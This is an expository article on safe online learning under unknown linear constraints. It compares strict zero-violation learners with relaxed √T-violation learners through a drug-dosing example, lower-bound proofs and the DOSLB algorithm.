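# Never breaking an unknown constraint versus breaking it a little: what each guarantee costs an online learner

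## The problem and the two guarantees

In online learning under unknown constraints, a branch of machine learning and optimisation, an algorithm called the learner chooses an action in each round. It must earn a high reward (or incur a low loss) while keeping a second quantity, such as toxicity, mechanical load or customer annoyance, below a fixed level. The learner knows the level, but it can find out how an action affects the second quantity only by acting.

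Researchers have built two kinds of algorithm for learning under an unknown constraint. A strict learner takes only actions that its data already show to be safe, so with high probability it satisfies the constraint in every round. A relaxed learner also takes actions that might break the constraint, but its total violation is provably small, typically about √T over T rounds.

The strict guarantee is plainly the better one to have, so the question is what a learner gives up for it. For linear constraints, the answer once seemed to be slower learning. When the losses change from round to round, the best strict algorithms fell short of the best safe action by an amount that grew like T^(2/3) over T rounds, compared with √T for relaxed algorithms. Over 10,000 rounds that is roughly 464 against 100, before constants. *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints*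 (Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh, 2024) then gave a strict algorithm that reaches √T up to logarithmic factors, so any remaining disadvantage of strictness for linear constraints must be in something other than the growth rate.

### A drug trial, one patient at a time

Suppose a trial has T patients, who arrive one by one, where T is called the horizon. For each patient, the learner picks a dose x between 0 and 1, and the average benefit equals the dose. The drug also has side effects, which doctors score. The average score is a·x, where a is unknown, and before the trial the doctors set a limit of 0.25 on this average. If a = 0.5, the best safe dose is 0.5, but the learner cannot know this at the start.

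In each round, the learner chooses a dose, then observes the patient's benefit and side-effect score. The score equals a·x plus a random deviation that reflects differences between patients. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) uses a more complex trial of the same kind as motivation, where the action is a combination of several drugs and the limits apply to the drop in heart or liver function.

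A limit of 0.25 is realistic. According to *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2019), early trials compare between 3 and 10 dose levels and typically aim at a toxicity probability between 0.2 and 0.35. Those trials look for the dose whose toxicity is closest to the target, above or below it, whereas here 0.25 is a ceiling.

Versions of the problem differ in what the learner sees. In a bandit problem, the learner sees only the reward of the action, or arm, it chose. In online convex optimisation, an adversary may pick a new convex loss function every round, and the learner sees the entire function after it acts. Hutchinson and colleagues study online convex optimisation where the learner also gets a noisy reading of the constraint, but only for the action it chose.

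### Regret, total violation and net violation

Regret is the total reward that the learner missed compared with the best action that satisfies the constraint. In the trial, with xₜ for the dose of patient t, it is

regret = Σ (0.5 − xₜ), summed over t = 1, …, T.

The choice of benchmark matters more when the constraint changes from round to round. Shie Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that if an adversary picks the constraints and the benchmark has to satisfy them only in sum over all rounds, no algorithm can keep both regret and violation growing more slowly than T (recalled in Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026, *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*). Work on adversarial constraints therefore compares the learner with an action that is feasible in every round.

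There are two ways to add up violations:

net violation = Σ (a·xₜ − 0.25)

total violation = Σ max(0, a·xₜ − 0.25)

In the net version, a cautious round counts as negative and offsets a breach in another round, while in the total version a safe round counts as zero. The two can differ widely even with four patients, for example if the learner alternates between the full dose and no dose.

| Patient | Dose | Average score | Net violation | Total violation | Benefit missed |
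|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | +0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | +0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Sum | | | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Patients 1 and 3 get a dose with twice the permitted side effects, and patients 2 and 4 get nothing. Regret and net violation are still both zero, as they would be if everyone had received the ideal dose of 0.5. Over 10,000 patients, the same pattern would overdose 5,000 people, with a net violation of zero and a total violation of 1,250.

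Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, objected to such cancellation early on and instead bounded the sum of squared positive parts, which weighs large breaches heavily. The alternating learner is a realistic concern. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024), a paper on reinforcement learning, traces the problem to primal-dual algorithms, which penalize breaking the constraint and adjust the penalty as they go. These algorithms tend to oscillate around the best solution and converge only on average. In the paper's simulations, the unmodified versions kept accumulating violations when cancellation was not allowed. The net count is reasonable for a budget, since a firm that overspends on Monday can save on Tuesday, but it makes no sense for patients.

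### The two guarantees in formulas

For a small failure probability δ that the designer chooses, the strict guarantee reads

P( a·xₜ ≤ 0.25 for every t = 1, …, T ) ≥ 1 − δ,

and the relaxed guarantee reads

P( Σ max(0, a·xₜ − 0.25) ≤ C·√T ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where C does not depend on T, except perhaps through logarithms. Some relaxed results bound only the net violation, so each theorem needs checking on this point. Yu and colleagues, for instance, prove √T regret and √T·log T violation, both in expectation and with high probability. When the constraints are random draws from a fixed distribution their bound concerns the net violation; for adversarial constraints they bound the total.

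A total violation of order √T can still leave many patients with doses above the limit. For example, if the total stays below 100 over 10,000 patients, the bound allows up to about 2,000 of them to receive a dose that exceeds the limit by more than 0.05.

"With high probability" refers to the learner's estimates. In the linear bandit setting of Chen and colleagues, the learner keeps a set of plausible values for the unknown quantities, and with probability at least 1 − δ that set contains the true values in every round. Every safety claim that rests on the set is then true, but the theorem guarantees nothing about a run in which the set misses the true values in some round. The margin of error grows only like the square root of log(1/δ), so reducing the chance of failure from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand widens it by about 40%. Hutchinson and colleagues also offer a version in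 expectation, in which the average over runs satisfies the constraint in each round, but this is a weaker guarantee for any single run.

None of this protects the individual patient, since the constraint concerns the average score at a given dose. At a dose of exactly 0.5 many patients would still have scores above 0.25. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, put the constraint on the realised outcome instead, in a model where outcomes vary more at higher doses. They keep two probabilities apart, δ for the random outcome of one patient and δ′ for the error in the estimates. In the trial their sufficient condition becomes

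x · ( a + κ·√(2·ln(1/δ)) ) ≤ 0.25,

where κ measures the noise. With κ = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the largest permissible dose drops from 0.5 to about 0.34, even for a learner that knows a exactly. And with 5% per patient, up to one patient in twenty may still exceed the limit. Most of the literature, and most of what follows, constrains the average.

### Why a strict learner needs a safe start

A strict learner has no readings before the first patient, so its first dose must be safe for every possible value of a. If a could be anything, only the zero dose qualifies. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) addresses the same difficulty, that the safe set depends on a parameter the learner does not know. Strict algorithms rely on a safe start, which is an action or set of actions known to be safe before learning begins. A relaxed learner can do without one. For example, the algorithm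 in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) begins by trying every action once.

How useful a safe start is depends on its slack, the distance between its constraint value and the limit. The zero dose has a slack of 0.25. Suppose the doctors also know from earlier work that a is at most 1. Then every dose up to 0.25 is safe before the first reading, and the learner can start exploring there. With half the slack, this interval would be half as long. Dragazis and Pacchiano construct their initial safe interval in the same way, from the limit and known bounds on the unknown parameters.

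In the theorem of Hutchinson and colleagues, the part of the regret bound due to the safety requirement is proportional to one over the slack, and the bound in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020) has the same inverse dependence. That paper also covers a learner that knows a safe action but not its slack. The learner repeats the safe action until it has a usable conservative estimate of the slack.

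Slack also lets a learner gamble on actions that might break the constraint. According to the review of the field in *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), algorithms with zero violation generally assume a known slack and a cap on how badly any one step can break the constraint. In the trial, a is at most 1, so the full dose scores at most 1. A learner that gives the full dose with probability one quarter, and otherwise gives nothing, keeps the expected score at or below the limit of 0.25. But the full dose may still score four times the limit for the patient who receives it. In their bandit paper, Chen and colleagues object to constraints on the expected score of such lotteries for this reason. The same objection applies to net violation, which averages over time rather than chance.

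### Confidence widths and the two sets

The average of n noisy readings lies within a distance of order 1/√n of the truth, so four times as many readings halve the uncertainty. This distance is the confidence width. For noise of scale 0.1 and a single check at 95% confidence, a standard bound puts it at about 0.27/√n. (To hold in all rounds at once, the width needs an additional factor of about √(log T).)

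Suppose the learner has given a dose of 0.25 to 100 patients and their average score is 0.125. The width is 0.027, so a lies between 0.39 and 0.61. Two sets of doses follow:

- The inner set holds the doses that are safe for every plausible a. It runs from 0 to 0.41.
- The outer set holds the doses that are safe for at least one plausible a. It runs from 0 to 0.64.

The true safe set, 0 to 0.5, lies between the inner and outer sets. After 400 patients with the same average, the inner set would grow to 0.45 and the outer set would shrink to 0.56.

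A strict learner may only play from the inner set. At a dose of 0.41 it gives up 0.09 of benefit per patient. The relaxed learners of Chen and colleagues choose from the outer set, which contains the best safe dose as long as the estimates hold. So a relaxed learner need not settle for less than the best safe dose, but at 0.64 it exceeds the side-effect limit by about 0.07. Either way the error in a round is roughly proportional to the width. (Hutchinson and colleagues use both sets in one algorithm, which a later section describes.)

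This is where √T comes from. If every round brings a useful reading, the width in round t is of order 1/√t, and the errors add up to at most a constant times

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√T ≤ 2√T.

The inequality holds because each term 1/√t is at most 2(√t − √(t−1)), and these differences sum to 2√T. For T = 100 the sum is 18.6 and the bound is 20; for T = 10,000 they are 198.5 and 200. With several drugs, the width depends on the direction of the action, and is small for mixtures that resemble earlier ones and large for new ones. The elliptic potential lemma helps bound the sum of the widths in this case by showing that no direction can stay uncertain for long if the learner keeps playing in it.

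The argument's weak point is its assumption that every round gives a useful reading. At the zero dose the score does not depend on a, and Dragazis and Pacchiano exclude such rounds from their estimates. A strict learner that stays at its safe start can have hardly any information after many rounds, and then the sum above does not apply.

### Why √T is the benchmark

Even a learner that knows its constraint perfectly cannot in general keep its regret from growing as √T. Suppose it chooses among K safe drugs for T patients, and every drug has a success rate of one half except one, which is better by √(K/T). With T/K patients per drug, its estimates are accurate only to about √(K/T), so it can hardly tell the better drug from the rest. Losing √(K/T) on most of the T patients adds up to a regret of about √(KT). *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives this argument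 and a theorem that every algorithm has regret of at least √(KT)/24 on some problem. With two drugs and 10,000 patients, √(KT) is 141 and the proven minimum is about 6, so the useful part of the theorem is the growth in T, not the number.

Such a result is a worst-case bound, which means it holds for every problem in a class. An algorithm may still do much better on most of them, as *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) notes. A gap-dependent bound (also called instance-dependent) improves when the wrong choices are clearly wrong. If two drugs differ by a gap Δ, the learner needs on the order of ln T/Δ² patients to be sure which is better and loses Δ on each, so its regret is about ln T/Δ. It also can never lose more than Δ·T. For T = 10,000 patients, and ignoring constants, the regret is about 31 for a gap of 0.3 and at most 10 for a gap of 0.001. The regret is largest in between,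 at a gap of order √(ln T/T), according to an exercise in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). Here that gap is 0.03, with a regret of about 300.

Gaps also help bound constraint violation. In the bandit paper by Chen and colleagues, an action that exceeds the limit by Γ drops out of the outer set after on the order of log T/Γ² tries, so it adds about log T/Γ to the total violation. The same algorithm has a worst-case bound of order √(KT·log T) that needs no gap.

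With a continuous dose there is no smallest gap, since a dose of 0.501 breaks the limit by only 0.0005. Known linear constraints restore a smallest gap, because the best action then sits at one of finitely many corners of the feasible region, and regret of order log² T becomes possible. If the constraints are unknown, the learner has to find where that corner is. Chen and colleagues prove in their linear bandit paper that either the regret or the total violation must then reach order √T on some problems, even ones whose corners differ widely in quality or safety.

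## One unknown number: the basic lower bound

Even in a trial with a single drug, regret or total violation must reach order √T. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama, 2024), the published version of the linear bandit paper by Chen and colleagues, proves this with the dosing problem from the previous section. The proof assumes normal noise in the scores with a standard deviation of 1, ten times that in the earlier examples.

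Suppose further that the drug is one of two. The harsh drug has a = (1+κ)/2 and the mild drug has a = (1−κ)/2, where κ is a small number below 1/4 (not the noise level that κ stood for in the formula of Dragazis and Pacchiano). The best safe dose is 1/(2(1+κ)) for the harsh drug and 1/(2(1−κ)) for the mild one. With κ = 0.01 this gives:

| | a | Best safe dose |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh drug | 0.505 | 0.495 |
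| Mild drug | 0.495 | 0.505 |

The figures swap places because 0.495 × 0.505 is almost exactly 1/4.

Gangrade and colleagues prove that for every learner there is a problem of this kind in which the expected regret or the expected total violation is at least of order √T. Regret here counts only shortfalls, so giving one patient too much does not make up for giving another too little. For a strict learner, this is the same as ordinary regret as long as its guarantee holds. The bound holds even if the learner knows both candidate values of a and knows that benefit equals dose, and a learner that knows less cannot do better.

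### The proof

Take the midpoint between the two best doses, m = 1/(2(1−κ²)). Every dose is on the wrong side of m for one of the two drugs:

- If the drug is mild and the dose is below m, the patient misses at least κ/(2(1−κ²)) of benefit, which is at least κ/2.
- If the drug is harsh and the dose is m or more, the score exceeds the limit by at least κ/(4(1−κ)), which is at least κ/4.

The violation is about half the shortfall because it is measured in score, and near a = 1/2 an extra unit of dose adds only half a unit of score. The paper's appendix is the better source for these constants, because the proof sketch in the main text puts the loss at 2κ and the threshold at 2/(1−κ²), which is larger than 1 and so cannot be a dose.

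We now bound how well the readings can distinguish the two drugs. At dose x, the drugs' average scores differ by κx. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how easily data separate two hypotheses, and for two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 it is half the squared difference of the means. Each round therefore contributes κ²x²/2, which is at most κ²/2. These contributions add up even when the learner chooses each dose based on earlier readings, so after T rounds the total D is at most Tκ²/2. The benefit readings contribute nothing, since they have the same distribution for both drugs.

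Now let A be the event that at least half of the patients get a dose of m or more. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, a standard tool for such proofs, limits how well any procedure can separate two hypotheses:

P(A | harsh) + P(not A | mild) ≥ ½ · exp(−D) ≥ ½ · exp(−Tκ²/2).

A is the wrong behaviour for the harsh drug, and its opposite is wrong for the mild one. By the inequality, any learner makes at least one of these mistakes with probability ¼·exp(−Tκ²/2) or more.

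It remains to price the mistakes. If A happens with the harsh drug, at least T/2 patients exceed the limit by κ/4 or more, which makes a total violation of at least κT/8. If A fails with the mild drug, more than T/2 patients each miss κ/2, which makes a regret of at least κT/4. Using the smaller of these figures for both,

max(expected regret if mild, expected violation if harsh) ≥ (κT/32) · exp(−Tκ²/2).

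The right-hand side is largest at κ = 1/√T, where it equals √T/(32√e), or about √T/53. Gangrade and colleagues round this down to √T/64. Since κ must stay below 1/4, the horizon must exceed 16 rounds.

The bound measures regret on one drug and violation on another. A learner that always gives 0.495 is perfect if the drug is harsh, and the theorem allows this. It rules out only a learner that does well on both drugs. The result also holds for trials with many drugs, because known limits can confine the mixture to a box so thin that only one direction matters.

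### What it means for 10,000 patients

With T = 10,000, the proven minimum is only about 1.9, partly because event A is crude. Applying the same inequality to each patient separately, and keeping κ/2 and κ/4 distinct, raises the minimum to about 5.

A strict learner loses much more. It must not give a dose above 0.495 as long as it cannot rule out the harsh drug. If the drug is mild, the best dose is 0.505, so the learner loses 0.01 per patient, or about 100 over the whole trial.

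After 10,000 doses of about 0.5, the standard error of the learner's estimate of a is 0.02, but the two candidates are only 0.01 apart, so the learner cannot reliably tell them apart in time. A rough probability bound confirms this. Suppose the strict learner has a failure probability of 1%. With the harsh drug, it then keeps every dose at or below 0.495 in at least 99% of runs. The divergence D is about 0.13 at such doses, so by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any event differs between the two drugs by at most √(D/2), or about 0.25. With the mild drug, the learner therefore also stays at or below 0.495 in at least 73% of runs, and it loses at least 100 in each of those runs.

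The argument works for any a, not only for values close to 1/2. There is always a slightly larger value that the learner cannot rule out from the data, and a strict learner has to stay within the limit that value would impose. Its regret is therefore of order √T on every such problem once T is large.

The loss is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. If the standard deviation is 0.1 instead of 1, the hardest pair of drugs is ten times closer together, and the loss falls from 100 to 10.

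### A strict rule and a relaxed rule

Two simple rules for choosing the dose show where the √T term can appear. After each round, the learner computes a confidence interval [L, U] for a.

- The strict rule gives the dose 1/(4U), which is safe if a is as large as the data allow.
- The relaxed rule gives the dose 1/(4L), or the full dose if that is smaller, which is safe only if a is as small as the data allow.

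These doses are the right-hand ends of the inner and outer sets. The strict rule starts at 0.25, the largest dose known in advance to be safe.

As long as the interval contains the true a, the strict rule never breaks the limit, but its dose falls short of the best safe dose by 1/(4a) − 1/(4U) = (U − a)/(4aU). This is close to U − a when a and U are both near 1/2. The relaxed rule never falls short of the best safe dose, but it exceeds the limit by a/(4L) − 1/4 = (a − L)/(4L), which is about half of a − L. With doses near 0.5, a 95% interval after n patients extends about 3.9/√n to each side of the estimate, so the shortfall and the excess each add up to order √T.

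A third rule divides 1/4 by the estimate itself, without using the interval. It gives too little when the estimate is too high and too much when it is too low. For a = 0.5 and 10,000 patients, the totals are roughly as follows.

| Divide 1/4 by | Regret (shortfalls only) | Total violation |
|---|---|---|
| the upper end U | 800 | 0 |
| the estimate | 160 | 80 |
| the lower end L | 0 | 340 |

The table's figures for the strict and relaxed rules assume that the estimate equals the true value, and its figures for the middle rule are averages over the noise. An interval that holds in all rounds at once must be wider, which would raise both the 800 and the 340.

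The √T moves from the regret column to the violation column as the rule becomes bolder, but the amount does not stay the same on the way. The middle rule has a fifth of the strict rule's regret and about a quarter of the relaxed rule's violation. Much of what the strict learner pays is the price of a safety margin wide enough that errors almost never reach the limit. All three rules pay order √T somewhere, as the theorem requires. (Whether 800 units of missed benefit are worse than 340 units of excess score depends on what a unit of each costs, which a later section takes up.)

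Strict methods therefore meet the lower bound on the regret side. Gangrade and colleagues' algorithm for many drugs, described in the next section, also meets it on the violation side, and its regret grows only like log² T.

### Why the problem looks easy

A lower bound of order √T usually comes from options that are nearly equally good, like the K drugs in the previous section. The dosing problem has no such options. Its corners are the ends of the permitted range and the dose at which the unknown constraint becomes binding. The zero dose loses at least 0.4 of benefit, and the full dose exceeds the limit by at least 1/8. Gangrade and colleagues call such a problem 1/8-well-separated. If the corners were known, it would be one of the easy cases, with regret of order log² T.

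The missing information is the position of the good corner. After t rounds, the learner's estimates of a and of the best dose are accurate to about 1/√t at best. Its estimate of the best dose can be near a half very early and still be off by 0.01 for most of its patients. Gangrade and colleagues describe this as a problem of precision, not hardness in the underlying optimisation.

The distance between the two drugs matters in the same way as the gap between two arms. A learner choosing between two known candidates has an unavoidable loss of order κ·min(T, 1/κ²). With 10,000 patients, that is about 100 for κ = 0.01. It is only about 10 for κ = 0.1, because 100 or so readings are enough to tell the candidates apart, and about 10 for κ = 0.001, because each mistake adds little loss.

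If precision is the obstacle, allowing only a few doses should remove it. For a finite set of actions, Gangrade and colleagues prove that their relaxed algorithm keeps both regret and total violation to order log² T, divided by the smallest gap. Suppose the trial permits only the doses 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The best safe dose is then 0.4 for both drugs, and 0.6 exceeds the limit by at least 0.047, so the learner no longer needs to know which drug it has.

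A strict learner may be worse off with a menu, though. Suppose the doses come in steps of 0.1 and the drug is mild, with a = 0.495. A dose of 0.5 scores 0.2475 and is safe, but the learner has to prove this from readings at 0.4, which takes nearly a million patients at 95% confidence. Until then it stays at 0.4 and loses 0.1 per patient, or 1,000 over the trial. With a continuous range of doses, it could have raised the dose gradually up to the limit. A relaxed learner that has ruled out 0.6 simply gives 0.5, which exceeds the limit by only 0.0025 even if the drug turns out to be harsh.

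### The bound depends on how violations are added up

Total violation adds up the excesses. Gangrade and colleagues also consider adding up each excess raised to a power h. In the two-drug problem, either the regret then reaches order √T or the penalty reaches order T^(1−h/2). Setting h = 1 gives the theorem above. With h = 1/2, the penalty's order in this bound rises to T^(3/4), so the relaxed learner looks worse under a measure that punishes small excesses heavily.

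With squares (h = 2), the lower bound on the penalty no longer grows with T, and the algorithm of Gangrade and colleagues keeps the sum of squares to order log² T. Yuan and Lamperski also bound a penalty of this type, the sum of squared positive parts. If a learner gives the midpoint dose to all 10,000 patients when the drug is harsh, each patient exceeds the limit by about 0.0025. The total violation is 25, the sum of squares is 0.06, and the number of patients above the limit is 10,000. A small bound on the sum of squares therefore doesn't rule out every patient being over the limit.

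### What the bound leaves open

The theorem applies to both strict and relaxed learners, so it cannot show that strictness slows learning. A strict learner has no violation to trade, so its regret must be at least of order √T, and the rule above achieves that rate. The same rate in T holds with d drugs, given a safe action to start from, where Gangrade and Saligrama's *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* reaches zero violation with regret of order √(d³T), up to logarithmic factors. The old idea that a strict learner needs regret of order T^(2/3) is therefore wrong in this setting.

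The theorem also doesn't show what happens when the safe start is close to the limit, because the zero dose has a slack of 0.25 for both drugs. Other lower bounds cover this case. Chen and colleagues report that *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* proves that strict learners cannot avoid regret that grows as the slack shrinks.

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) gives a similar result for reinforcement learning algorithms that satisfy the constraints in every episode. Their regret must be at least of order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), where ρ and d are margins below the limit and d is the margin of the learner's starting policy. The proof of the √T/ρ term again uses two nearly identical problems. In one, a high-reward action exactly meets the limit, and in the other it exceeds the limit by about 1/√T. Requiring strict satisfaction leaves the power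 of T at one half but adds the factor 1/ρ.

Slack also keeps the two best doses close together. When a changes by 0.01, the best dose changes by about 0.01, so confusing the two drugs is a small mistake. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) gives a pair of problems whose best actions are far apart. The action is again a number x between 0 and 1, larger is better, and ρ is a small positive number. In problem A the constraint is ρ(x − 1) ≤ 0, which every action satisfies, so the best action is 1. In problem B the constraint is ρx ≤ 0, which only x = 0 satisfies, with no slack. The two constraints differ by only ρ, but the best action changes from 1 to 0.

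Regret and violation then trade off far more steeply. An algorithm that guarantees a violation of at most B must have a regret of at least (T/4)·exp(−4B²/(σ²T)), where T is the number of rounds and σ is the noise level. For T = 10,000 and σ = 1, this lower bound is about 46 when the permitted violation is 100 and about 920 when it is 50. As the permitted violation approaches zero, the bound approaches T/4, which is 2,500 in this example and grows linearly with T.

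## Linear bandits with an unknown feasible region

Suppose the trial now gives each patient a mixture of two drugs, in amounts x₁ and x₂. The average benefit is x₁ + 2x₂, and the average side-effect score is x₂, with a limit of 0.5. The doctors also require from the start that x₁ be at most 1 and that x₂ be between 0 and x₁. The best safe mixture is (1, 0.5), with a benefit of 2.

The learner knows the rules and the limit but not the weights in the two formulas. It must learn that the second drug helps twice as much as the first and that only the second has side effects. After each patient, it gets noisy readings of the benefit and the score. This is a safe linear bandit, and Gangrade and colleagues use the same numbers, without the medical story, as their running example. In general, there are d drugs and any number of unknown constraints, and the learner chooses its mixtures from a known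 polytope (a region with flat sides).

With one drug, the learner only had to find out how high the dose could go. With two, it also has to find the right direction in which to change the doses, and learn which of the limits and rules will keep it from going further in that direction.

### DOSLB step by step

Chen and colleagues call their relaxed algorithm DOSLB, for Doubly-Optimistic Safe Linear Bandit. (The published version renames it DOSS.) In each round it does the following:

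1. It estimates the benefit weights and the score weights by least squares from all readings so far, with a small penalty that keeps the estimates stable while readings are few.
2. It draws a confidence ellipsoid around each estimate, which contains the weights that are still plausible.
3. It forms the outer set from the plausible score weights and the known rules.
4. From the outer set it picks the mixture with the highest benefit under any plausible benefit weights.
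5. It gives this mixture to the next patient and adds the two readings to its data.

The ellipsoids matter only through the confidence width they give to each mixture x, which is

w(x) = r·√(xᵀV⁻¹x), with V = I + Σ xₛxₛᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, the sum runs over all past mixtures, and the radius r grows only like √(d·log T). Suppose the first 100 patients all received (1, 0), the full dose of the first drug alone. The width at (1, 0) is then about 0.1·r, while the width at (1, 1) is still about r because no patient has received the second drug.

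In steps 3 and 4, the lowest plausible score of x is its estimated score minus w(x), and the highest plausible benefit is its estimated benefit plus w(x). DOSLB maximises the highest plausible benefit over all mixtures whose lowest plausible score is at most the limit. A strict algorithm would instead require the estimated score plus w(x) to be at most the limit, which gives the inner set.

As long as the ellipsoids contain the true weights, the best safe mixture lies in the outer set, so the optimistic benefit of the chosen mixture is at least the true benefit of the best safe one. The true benefit of the chosen mixture is at most 2w(x) below its optimistic value, so the patient misses at most 2w(x) of benefit. Similarly, the score exceeds the limit by at most 2w(x). By the elliptic potential lemma, the squares of the uncertainties w(x) sum to at most order d²·log² T, so the uncertainties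 sum to at most order d√T, ignoring logarithms. Regret and total violation are therefore at most of this order for any convex region, with or without corners.

### Which limits bind

When the region has corners, the regret bound is far too loose. But the log² T regret that is possible with known corners seems unattainable, because when the limit is unknown, the corners of the estimated region move whenever the estimates change.

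Gangrade and colleagues identify a corner by the constraints that meet there, not by its location. With two drugs, two constraints fix a corner, so the example's four constraints (the unknown limit and the three rules) give six pairs. Each action of DOSLB is a corner of some plausible region, so in every round the learner in effect picks at least one of these pairs. The last column of the table gives, for each pair, the smallest uncertainty u = 2w(x) at which DOSLB could still pick it.

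| Constraints that fix the mixture | True corner | Benefit | Excess over the limit | Uncertainty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| limit, x₁ ≤ 1 | (1, 0.5) | 2 | 0 | best mixture |
| limit, x₂ ≤ x₁ | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0 | 1/8 |
| x₂ ≤ x₁, x₁ ≤ 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≥ 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| limit, x₂ ≥ 0 | none (parallel lines) | | | 1 |
| x₂ ≤ x₁, x₂ ≥ 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

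The figure of 1/8 comes from an upper and a lower bound on the true benefit. If the learner bets that the limit and the rule x₂ ≤ x₁ both bind, it gives equal amounts z of both drugs, and z differs from 0.5 by at most u. The true benefit, 3z, is then at most 1.5 + 3u. Because the choice is optimistic, the true benefit is also at least 2 − u. Both bounds can hold only if u is at least 1/8. The unsafe corner (1, 1) exceeds the limit by 0.5, so it drops out of the outer set once the uncertainty there is below 0.5.

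Every wrong bet therefore adds at least 1/64 to the sum of squared uncertainties, so the number of wrong bets is at most 64 times that sum, which is itself at most of order d²·log² T. In each of these rounds the patient misses at most u, which is at most 8u², so the regret from wrong bets is also at most of order d²·log² T.

In the remaining rounds, the learner chooses the right pair. It gives the full dose of the first drug and as much of the second as the loosest plausible limit allows. The true limit is one of the plausible ones, so the patient gets at least 0.5 of the second drug and misses no benefit. Gangrade and colleagues prove in general that such rounds add no regret after the first d rounds.

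So the learner finds out which limit binds long before it knows exactly where that limit lies. Chen and colleagues note that a firm could use this to establish that customer annoyance is limiting its offers, even if it cannot model exactly what annoys its customers.

### The bounds, and what a tolerance changes

Let G be the smallest uncertainty at which a wrong bet is possible (1/8 in the example). By Theorem 18 of the published paper, DOSLB has, with high probability,

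regret of order d²·log² T / G and total violation of order d√T,

where both expressions leave out smaller logarithmic terms. The number of unknown limits enters only through its logarithm. By the lower bound for one unknown number, regret or total violation has to reach √T on some problems, and DOSLB puts the whole of that cost on violation. Some dependence on G is also unavoidable. Any algorithm that keeps both quantities well below T in all problems must have, on some problem with a gap of about G, a regret or violation of order log T/G.

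The proof requires the constraints that meet at the best mixture to be genuinely different. Two copies of the same limit, for example, would break it. In ordinary linear programming one would delete the duplicate, but here the learner cannot tell that there is one. Gangrade and colleagues believe the condition comes from their method of proof and could be removed, but they have no proof without it.

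Most of the total violation comes from small excesses. Suppose the doctors tolerate excesses up to ε and add up only the larger ones. This sum is at most of order d²·log² T/ε. As with wrong bets, this is because an excess above ε requires an uncertainty above ε, and the sum of the squared uncertainties is limited. DOSLB does not take ε as an input, and the bound holds for every ε at once, so the doctors can choose a tolerance after the trial.

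This bound adds little for 10,000 patients. Ignoring constants, it is lower than the ordinary bound on total violation only if ε is above d·log T/√T. For two drugs and 10,000 patients, that threshold is 0.18, more than a third of the limit in the example. With a million patients, it drops to about 0.03.

Gangrade and colleagues also study limits whose weights can take only finitely many values. In drug discovery, for instance, a compound either attaches to a receptor or does not, so the weights are 0 or 1. The learner can then identify the binding limit exactly, and both regret and total violation are of order log² T.

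DOSLB requires a lot of computation. The outer set is a union of many polytopes and is generally not convex, and finding the best mixture in it is NP-hard. For their simulation, Gangrade and colleagues replaced each ellipsoid with a polytope that has 2d corners, which widens the confidence sets. The learner then solves (2d)^(U+1) convex problems in every round, where U is the number of unknown limits. That is 16 problems per round in the example, but about 2 × 10¹⁴ for ten drugs and ten limits.

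### Strict algorithms and the inner set

Like DOSLB, strict algorithms are optimistic about benefit, but they choose only from the inner set. As far as Chen and colleagues know, *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* was the first paper to take this approach for linear bandits. In its model, the safety limit depends on the same unknown weights as the loss, so each loss measurement also gives information about safety. The learner explores within a region it knows is safe, then commits to what it has found.

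Ahmadreza Moradipari and co-authors refined this in 2021 with Safe-LTS, an algorithm that doesn't separate the two phases. It uses Thompson sampling, adding random noise to the estimated benefit weights and then choosing the best mixture as if the noisy weights were true. Directions with few readings get more noise, so the learner tries them from time to time. The noise affects only the benefit, and the mixture must still lie in the inner set.

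*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, by Aldo Pacchiano and co-authors, lets the learner choose a probability distribution over actions. According to *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024), their constraint holds in expectation, and later work by Pacchiano's group and by Spencer Hutchinson's strengthened this to high probability. Hutchinson and co-authors also proposed directional optimism, in which the learner first chooses an optimistic mixture from the outer set, as DOSLB does, and then scales it back toward a safe action until it lies in the inner set.

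All these methods have regret of order √T. They also need a safe action with positive slack, and Gangrade and colleagues complain that the literature leaves out what it takes to find one. Giving no treatment does not always provide that slack. In their example, any dose of one compound needs a proportional dose of another to control its side effects, so the constraint is a₁x₁ − a₂x₂ ≤ 0. Giving no treatment then scores exactly 0, which is allowed but leaves no slack, so a strict method cannot start from there.

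### Where the slack factor comes from

The argument for DOSLB relied on the best safe mixture being in the outer set. That mixture usually isn't in the inner set, because it meets a limit exactly and so would break that limit under some of the plausible weights. A strict learner therefore has to play something between the best mixture and its safe action.

Let Γ be the slack of the safe action and Δ its reward gap, meaning the benefit it misses compared with the best safe mixture. Suppose the learner is uncertain by u about the score. If it moves a fraction u/Γ of the way from the best mixture back to the safe action, it gains u in slack, which is enough to be sure of safety. This costs Δ·u/Γ in benefit. Uncertainty about the benefit itself costs another u, as it does for DOSLB, so the patient misses about

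u·(1 + Δ/Γ).

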